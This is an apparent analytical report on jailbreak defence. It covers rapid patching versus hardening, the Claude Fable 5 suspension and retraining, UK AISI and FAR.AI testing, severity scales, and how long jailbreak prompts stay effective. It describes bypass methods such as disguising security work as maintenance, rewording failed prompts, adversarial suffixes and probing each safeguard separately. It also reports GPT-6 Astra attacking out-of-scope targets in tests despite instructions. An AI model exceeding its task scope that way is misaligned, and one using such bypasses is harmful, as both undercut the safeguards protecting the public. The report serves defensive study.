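| Model's weights | Usually weeks to months | Can extend to some unseen attacks | More refusals of harmless requests, and new safety tests |

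A developer could use a text filter to block an exact prompt that is spreading online, retrain a classifier the next day, and then include the attack in the next model's safety training. Piet and colleagues give speed as a main reason for keeping the classifier separate from the model. Retraining a leading model is so expensive and slow that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

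An added instruction also relies on the target model to refuse, so retries can succeed, as with the defence Zhang and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues added their text to the user's message, so the same wording in a system prompt might work better or worse.

### Patching quickly or hardening before release

Attackers who adapt to a published defence have often broken it, sometimes within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that developers should concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and patching them quickly. They point to computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on resisting manipulated images produced little lasting progress. If every defence eventually fails, a company may benefit more from being able to respond within a day than from spending a year looking for a perfect defence.

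The main objection is that a patch always comes after at least one successful jailbreak. Sangfor's automatic alert for new kinds of harm cannot go off until 30 similar conversations have reached the system. That may be acceptable for gambling advice, but it is far too late if one detailed answer could help someone build a weapon. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid patching may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. They argue that it works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones. They also suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, so that developers are more likely to learn of them before malicious users do.

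The reason to harden a system before release is to prevent those severe, irreversible harms. Anthropic's tests show that a company can make universal jailbreaks hard to find while refusing only one ordinary request in 2,000. Supporters of rapid patching can reply that such jailbreaks can still exist, since experts broke one of the versions. A defence that is never updated also becomes less effective as attacks change, as Piet and colleagues found with their detector. A developer who tries to stop every possible attack in advance may also block many harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's deliberately wide boundary.

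The two approaches are compatible, and some of the same people have worked on both. Peng, Perez and Sharma worked on *Rapid Response* and later on *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A simple calculation shows how the approaches combine. If users make $\lambda$ attempts a day, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the developer takes $D$ days to notice and patch the jailbreak, the expected number of successes before the patch is

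$$\lambda p D$$

and the chance of at least one is about $1-e^{-\lambda pD}$. Hardening reduces $p$, and rapid patching reduces $D$.

Suppose users make 100 jailbreak attempts a day, half of them succeed, and a patch takes three days. The expected number of successes before the patch is 150. Patching within one day reduces it to 50, which helps a lot if each success does a little harm, but hardly at all if the first success is catastrophic. Hardening the system so that only 0.5% of attempts succeed reduces the expected number to 1.5 even with the three-day patch, but there is still a 78% chance of at least one success. Combining this hardening with a one-day patch lowers that chance to 39%.

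In practice, $p$ and $D$ are not independent. A jailbreak that rarely works produces fewer harmful answers for the developer to notice, so the developer may take longer to patch a hardened system. Developers cannot patch downloaded copies of open-weight models, so $D$ has no limit for those copies, and any protection from the developer must be built in before release.

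## How deployed systems were patched in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can tell how long a developer took to patch a jailbreak only if both the discovery and the fix have public dates. For Claude Fable 5, that record is nearly complete. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June after the US government acted on a reported bypass, and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. The public record on OpenAI's models has fewer dates but covers more rounds of testing by UK AISI.

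### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The fear was that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone those abilities.

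Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* describes how the model refused to review the security of code with known flaws, but did much the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. After a few more steps, it also wrote test scripts.

Most public information about the next day comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources in the government and close to Anthropic. Times in the table are US Eastern.

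| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 11 June, night | Amazon shares its report with administration officials | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official who spoke to Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source who spoke to Axios |
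| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

At least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning. The Commerce Department issued the directive, as a US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

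A suspension is the fastest fix available, but it stops every legitimate request along with every jailbreak. The public could use the bypass for less than four days, but Anthropic and the government needed another 18 days to agree on a version that could go back on sale. Those 18 days included negotiation, outside testing and training the classifier, and Anthropic does not say how long each took.

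A company could do little within the 90-minute deadline except switch the model off or perhaps add a crude text filter. Even Sangfor's largely automated system needs 16 hours to retrain and check a small classifier.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

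That figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it tested or whether they included reworded versions. The figure also doesn't show how likely someone is to succeed by repeatedly rewording the prompt. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 versions would give an even chance of at least one success.

Anthropic's claims about other techniques are more general. When it announced Fable 5's return, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. Four weeks after its return, Fable 5 withstood the attacks that the research organisation FAR.AI used for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claims on social media of a same-day second bypass are unconfirmed, so they don't show how long the patch lasted.

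Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though this is the company's summary of its examiner's opinion. That opinion is surprising given the suspension, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the directive. If CAISI's researchers thought that highly of the original safeguards, the government presumably objected to this particular bypass or to how Anthropic responded to it.

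The patch also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh these mistakes against the 99%. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists debugging and fixing simple or already known flaws among the harmless uses that its classifiers are not meant to block. Some mistakes were hard to avoid, though, because a security review disguised as maintenance looks so much like real maintenance.

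### How serious the bypass was

On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor, already public flaws, and that other available models could find them without any bypass. Eighteen days later, it said that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also said that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which its first statement did not mention. All eight models that Anthropic tested on this task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

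The government has not published its evidence. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had passed the level set by Mythos. The official was judging the model's overall capability, while Anthropic was judging the answers the bypass produced.

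Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that those particular answers gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, because less capable models can also find simple flaws, so finding them does not show whether a bypass unlocks a model's most advanced skills. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to those models, but it does not describe a test of this kind, and the officials who spoke to Axios did not cite one.

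Anthropic's case is weakest on the exploit code. The company calls what the bypass unlocked routine defensive work, but its published categories place exploit development under high-risk dual use, which it aims to block for Fable 5. The demonstration may be harmless in practice, since Haiku 4.5 can also write it, but it came from a kind of request that the safeguards were supposed to stop.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped found bug bounty programmes, says she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, which Anthropic gave her. She says that the researchers asked the questions any defender would ask, that no jailbreak took place, and that the US government's response was far out of proportion. More than a hundred security experts joined her in asking the government to reverse the controls. They argued that such models are valuable to defenders, though most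 of them had presumably not seen the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the bypass minor at most, while acknowledging very limited knowledge of the details.

The government cared at least as much about the speed of Anthropic's response as about the severity of the jailbreak. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, similarly says the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On this account, the two sides lost time over whether the finding needed an urgent fix, and training the classifier faster would not have helped with that.

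### A safeguard that became looser

Fable 5's biology safeguards became less strict after launch. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, with advice from internal and external experts. The company then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 should now answer most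 questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

A classifier can block fewer requests without becoming a weaker safeguard if it gets better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it also says it moved the boundary so that the classifier blocks fewer questions that are very likely harmless. In its June post, the company had described blocking such questions as a safety margin against jailbreaks, because a disguised request that slips just past the classifier's boundary may still reach only harmless material. Narrowing that margin should therefore make some disguised requests slightly more likely to reach dangerous material. Anthropic gives no jailbreak results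 from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much more likely.

A biology prompt that failed every time in July may work unchanged in August. Even a prompt that the classifier still blocks can get a different answer, because Fable 5 now passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which it used in June. Testers who record only whether the user got a helpful answer could mistake either change for a new jailbreak.

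Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. A model may be working as intended when it refuses a request from an ordinary account but answers the same request from a verified one.

### Before release: UK AISI and OpenAI

Fable 5's bypass became known after the model's public release. UK AISI does much of its testing early enough for the developer to fix the jailbreaks it finds before release. If the fix works and nobody else finds the same jailbreak, the public makes no attempts with it before the patch.

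OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix holds. OpenAI released the model with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks in which the model works through many steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final set-up held because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

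The outside check of OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 remains unfinished. This matters because a fix that works in the laboratory can still fail in the product if one setting is wrong or one route into the model bypasses the new classifier. Testers therefore need to attack the version that users will get.

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent, a security vendor, summarises this finding from OpenAI's system card in its post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected people to find more.

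If OpenAI patched each round's jailbreaks before the next round began, each set of patches left at least one other universal jailbreak that the same testers could find. That would fit Sangfor's experience that a fix for one threat protects little against another. The rounds may also have covered different unfinished versions of the safeguards, in which case the repeated successes are weaker evidence about the fixes.

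The jailbreaks that UK AISI found also appeared to leave GPT-5.6's abilities intact. The model could still do long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and it did about as well as usual on public tests of offensive security. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had found that some disguises that got past their classifiers made the model's science answers much worse. Developers evidently cannot count on that loss of quality to limit harm when a jailbreak gets through.

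OpenAI has tried to find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before outsiders do. Its automated searches used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. The company says it will keep running such searches while the model is in use, and that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

FAR.AI's attacks on the released GPT-5.6 Sol failed in July. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's successes, because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks. But the two teams used different methods, so a better safeguard is only one possible reason for the different results.

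Patches against cyber jailbreaks are also little evidence of how well a model is protected on other subjects. SecureBio, an outside organisation, sent GPT-5.6 Sol biology requests at several levels of risk for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model answered 99% of the safe requests and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. The test didn't use jailbreaks, and a user of the tested version wouldn't have needed one for about a third of the high-risk requests.

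### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In UK AISI's published test of the model, the testers switched off the cyber classifiers and watched how it behaved in a simulated network (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026), so the results do not show how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

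Nobody was trying to jailbreak Astra in these runs, but the results show how much depends on the classifiers that normally surround it. UK AISI also tested a fix on a small scale by rewriting the task to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. UK AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

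More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which the security company Gray Swan tests each new model on private sets of attacks. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In reports dated November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in tests of help with chemical weapons. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's figure was 6.2%. Jailbreaks of current models therefore still work some of the time, though these rates don't show whether the developers have since fixed the attacks that succeeded.

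The next table compares the cases. A question mark means the detail was not checked, so the developer or UK AISI may have published it.

| Model | What testers found | Time to a fix | Did anyone retest the fix? | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.5 | A universal cyber jailbreak, developed in six hours | ? | The Decoder: UK AISI could not verify the final set-up | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 |
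| Claude Fable 5 | A narrow cyber bypass, reported by Amazon | At most 18 days after the suspension | Anthropic: over 99% blocked for that technique; CAISI also tested the new safeguards | Held against FAR.AI's attacks in July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch | ? | OpenAI says it retests reported jailbreaks; outside retest: ? | Held against FAR.AI's attacks in July |
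| GPT-6 Astra | ? (the published test ran without cyber classifiers) | ? | ? | ? |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | Some single attempts succeeded in Gray Swan's tests | ? | ? | ? |

The two cases with the clearest results are GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Government testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before release, while another company found a narrow one in Fable 5 after release. These cases are too different to support a comparison of the two developers' speed. The table gives a firm time only for Fable 5, and that time is an upper limit that includes a dispute with the government.

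### What bug bounties add

After someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer has to learn of it, decide how urgent it is, build a fix, then test and release it. Suppose these steps take ten days, three days, one day and two days, for a total of 16. Halving the time to build a fix would save half a day, while learning of the jailbreak eight days sooner would halve the total.

Bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to report weaknesses, usually for a reward, are meant to shorten the first step. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks of the model on the platform HackerOne and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

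In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* described Anthropic's programme as more open than usual. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. Those reports could help the other companies respond faster, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model is often worth trying on another's.

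Reporting a jailbreak privately and agreeing with the developer on when to publish it lets the developer patch it while few people know of it. If somebody posts a working jailbreak online first, daily attempts to use it can rise sharply before the developer has a fix.

However, the programme pays nothing, although Anthropic previously offered up to $15,000 to people who tested its first classifiers. Finding a serious jailbreak of a well-guarded model can take hundreds of hours, and someone who has spent that long may prefer to sell it or keep it private. The programme also covers only cyber jailbreaks, not those involving chemical or biological weapons, where a single success could do the most harm. According to AI Frontiers, most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

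A bounty would probably not have changed events in June, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest business partners and could presumably reach the company without a public form. The disagreement began at the second step, over how urgent the finding was.

### Scoring how urgent a jailbreak is

Anthropic published a draft scale for this second step in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

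- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to patch the jailbreak, or if one of its outputs is dangerous enough by itself. An unreliable technique can therefore get a high rating if someone has used it to find, say, a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

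Capability gain counts for more than the other ratings, because a zero there makes the overall score CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without a patch, once other tools can do the same thing. It can also rise without any change in the model, if somebody posts the technique online and makes it easier to find.

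If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also score zero, even though the technique was easy to use and newspapers had described it. Anthropic drafted this rule within weeks of losing its best public model over such a finding, so it has an interest in the result. The rule's reasoning is still sound, because blocking something that attackers can get from many other models protects very little.

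Officials could accept the scale and still disagree about the score, but that is a narrower question, which testers can answer by giving the same tasks to other models. This takes far less time than arguing about whether a model threatens national security. The answer would only be as good as the choice of tasks, and for Fable 5 they would need to include flaws that weaker models cannot find.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar system. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings from zero to three that closely resemble Anthropic's, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write them. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood, and they combine into an overall rating from low to critical. As in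 Anthropic's system, the rating for capability gain limits the rest. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Developers should still address a finding rated zero, using their ordinary policies and security ratings.

Kumari writes in *Explained* that the system is meant to give developers a common way to measure these bypasses and identify which weaknesses need attention. With a common score, a company that receives fifty reports in a week could handle the worst first, and two companies with the same problem could agree on its urgency. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then, so it is too early for it to have sped up any response.

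Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks on its own scale as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This class would include a jailbreak that attackers were already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The promise depends on confirming the severity, and Anthropic and the government could not agree on that step in June. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

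## How long jailbreaks last across months and model versions

Too few deployed jailbreaks have public dates for both the discovery and the fix to estimate a typical lifetime. Researchers have learned more by testing old jailbreaks on newer versions of a model, mostly models from 2023 and 2024. Exact prompts often stopped working within months, but the techniques behind them lasted much longer.

### The 240-day figure

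In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had "persisted online for over 240 days".

The prompt stayed in circulation for 240 days, but its success rate comes from tests on the March 2023 versions of the two models. The paper therefore doesn't show that the prompt worked for 240 days before OpenAI patched it, as people sometimes claim. People can keep sharing a prompt long after it stops working, or stop sharing it while it still works.

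How long a jailbreak prompt stays online is some evidence of whether it works. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and came from about two accounts each, while the larger families lasted 208 days and involved about 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that people copy and rework a prompt when it works and soon drop it when it doesn't. But the measured lifespans also depend on how long the source websites kept updating. One of them, JailbreakChat, stopped after May 2023, so any prompt found only there appears to end by then.

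### Old prompts on newer versions

In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues checked whether the prompts still worked by combining 55 prompts from the 11 largest families with 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics. The table shows the share of questions that each of three dated versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
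| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the test included questions on legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning, which the model usually answered. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of questions without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

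The prompts were almost as effective in June as in March, but by November they had lost most of their effect. The November version was four times as likely to answer a question without a jailbreak as with one. It refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the failed prompts, so the refusals depended on the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks. Three of the 129 prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time.

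Chao and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2024, after they published their benchmark's prompts. One of the attacks, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request. The researchers generated the strings on Vicuna, an open-weight model, then tested them on OpenAI's models, where they worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of those to GPT-4. After publication, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, according to a note that dates these tests to 5 June 2024. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the drop must have been on GPT-3.5.

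The benchmark has 100 requests, so a drop from 47 successes to about five is far too large to be chance. Chao and colleagues say safety patches are the likely cause, though they could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. They had shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publication, which gave OpenAI the examples it needed to build a patch, so a prompt kept secret may last much longer.

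### Whether newer versions are harder to jailbreak

A newer version of a model is not always harder to jailbreak. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Their preprint (2023) lists 33 versions: ten of GPT, 13 of Llama and ten of Qwen.

They used three automated attacks (GPTfuzz, PAIR and TAP) on a set of forbidden questions and ran each test three times, with GPT-4 as the judge. For each version they measured the share of plain questions it rejected, $C$, and the share it rejected under attack, $R$. They also calculated the relative drop:

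$$\frac{C-R}{C}$$

This last measure can make a more resistant version look worse. If a version rejects 50% of plain questions and 45% under attack, the relative drop is 10%. If a newer version rejects 100% and 80%, the relative drop is 20%, although it resists the attack far better. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the smallest Qwen models, where the newer versions had the largest drop but gave fewer harmful answers. The table therefore uses the rejection rate under attack.

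| Models | How resistance to the three attacks changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Improved in November 2023, then worsened in January 2024 |
| GPT-4 | Best in January 2024; the April 2024 version was the weakest of all against GPTfuzz |
| GPT-4o | Best in November 2024, the latest version tested |
| Llama chat models, 7 to 8 billion weights | Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 against two attacks and worse against GPTfuzz |
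| Qwen, 7 to 8 billion weights | Improved with newer versions |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Qwen3 did worse than earlier versions |
| Qwen, 72 billion weights | No safer with newer versions |

The paper's summary makes Llama 3 look worse than this table does, probably because it also covers base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Every version of Llama, including the base models, rejected nearly all the plain questions. Base models have not learned to refuse, so the judge was presumably counting rambling or useless answers as rejections. Comparing the chat models is more informative. The paper contradicts itself about the largest Llama models, naming both the first and the third generation as the most resistant to GPTfuzz.

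The GPT-3.5 results show how a jailbreak could come back after a patch. The November 2023 version resisted jailbreaks best but did worst on ordinary classification tasks. It scored 18.9% at labeling a text's sentiment as positive or negative, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. This was partly because it often ignored the required answer format, but Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems also caused some of the loss. The January version regained much of the accuracy and lost some of the resistance, as would be expected if OpenAI had loosened those systems, though it has not said so.

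The researchers trained a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples to test whether safety training can have this side effect. The model became better at resisting all three jailbreak attacks but worse at three of five classification tasks. A developer who gets complaints about the lost accuracy has a reason to undo part of a fix.

Many outside developers may never have used the November version, because OpenAI's general name for GPT-3.5 pointed to the June 2023 version until 16 February 2024, then switched directly to the January 2024 version. For anyone who used that name, the prompts that Shen and colleagues found ineffective in November may have kept working for at least another three months. Neither study tested these prompts on the January version, so it is unclear whether they worked there too.

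Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024, and the February switch showed up clearly in the GPT-3.5 results. But they ran only the classification tasks each week to save time, so the study has no weekly jailbreak results.

### Exact prompts and techniques

Rewording the failed prompts restored some of their effectiveness. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased them or added spelling mistakes, the average success rate on the November version rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. The highest rate for any single prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate.

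An exact prompt therefore stopped working with the November version, but its technique still worked after a few changes. The earliest large family in the collection, which asks the model to play a character without rules, first appeared on 8 January 2023, and the researchers last saw a new prompt from it that October. Yet Sangfor, the security company in Shenzhen, still included role-play among the threats it built a patch for in its 2026 study.

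Some techniques have no fixed wording to block. PAIR, for example, writes and revises a new prompt for each request. In 2024 tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34% of those to GPT-4. The most popular template from JailbreakChat failed on every request to both models, probably because OpenAI had patched it in response to its popularity.

Jailbreak techniques also last because the people who share them keep updating them. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts whose owners had worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. The most active user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Someone who checked only this user's first prompt would have recorded it as short-lived, even if a later version still worked.

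### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

UK AISI's testers also measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, because a patch hardly slows an attacker who can replace a jailbreak in ten minutes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second.

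Davies credits this improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. In a competition his team ran with Gray Swan, the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. On one model, his team needed about five hours to unlock help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single time for a model is therefore of little use unless the type of request is also given.

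Davies calls the time needed to develop a jailbreak a rough measure, and it depends on the testers as well as the model. His team's methods improve each year, so the same number of hours in a later test could mean a stronger safeguard. UK AISI later took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but this isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for the model in the talk, because the testers had more experience and the domain may have been different.

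Search time and lifetime together determine how often an attacker has a working jailbreak. Suppose each jailbreak lasts $L$ hours on average, and the attacker starts looking for a new one when the old one fails and needs $F$ hours to find it. The share of time with a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{L}{L+F}$$

| Time to find a replacement | Each jailbreak lasts one day | Each jailbreak lasts 30 days |
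|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 99% |
| 500 hours | 5% | 59% |

Raising the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is a real improvement, but it makes little difference to an expert if patches take a month. It matters more for less skilled attackers, who might need hundreds of hours to find a jailbreak that UK AISI's testers find in seven. The formula assumes that the attacker searches around the clock and has no spare jailbreaks. An attacker with a spare could switch to it after a patch without losing any time.

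### What FAR.AI's search cost

Effort can also be measured in money. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same search for universal jailbreaks on four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It built 1,000 attacks by combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques at random, and another 500 by combining them with guidance from experts.

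| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Total | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones met the threshold. The search used only known techniques, so these results also show that a technique can still work on some models after it is published. If it fails against one company's model, an attacker can switch to another company's model, where it may still work.

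The $14,200 figure is a lower limit because the search ended without a success. The cost of a successful jailbreak could be slightly higher or many times higher. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

None of the 1,500 attacks succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.2%, but only for further attacks of the same kind. FAR.AI left out more expensive attacks that adapt to the model's responses. It also measured only whether the safeguards failed, not how useful the answers would have been to an attacker.

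### Why experts can still succeed

OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported may explain some of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to FAR.AI's search. But such a search can also miss jailbreaks that experts could find.

The developer can read about the same 60 techniques and train a classifier on them, but an expert can try something that isn't on the list and use the response to adjust the next attempt. Experts who work with the developer may also have more time, looser account limits and more information about the safeguards.

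Seeing how each safeguard responded can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to get past a system with several layers. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and a random attack has an independent one-in-20 chance of getting past each. A tester who sees only whether the whole attack worked would need 8,000 attempts on average to get past all three. If the tester could see each safeguard's response and solve them separately, it would take about 20 attempts for each, or 60 in total. The real gap is probably smaller, because real safeguards are not independent and a change that gets past one may trigger another. Still, developers have good reason to hide from ordinary users which safeguard blocked a request.

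### Open weights

Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are the one case where a jailbreak may never expire, because the developer can't change files on someone else's computer. The prompt's chance of success stays the same as long as the weights, settings and surrounding software do.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still defend against jailbreaks by adding a classifier or moving to a newer version, just as it could with a closed model. But the fix applies only to that company's service. Anyone can avoid it by running the old weights privately or using another host that hasn't made the change.

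Davies says that safeguards have improved much less for open-weight models, whose weights attackers can change, than for closed ones. Users who upgrade an open-weight model may not get a safer one, as the larger Qwen models show.

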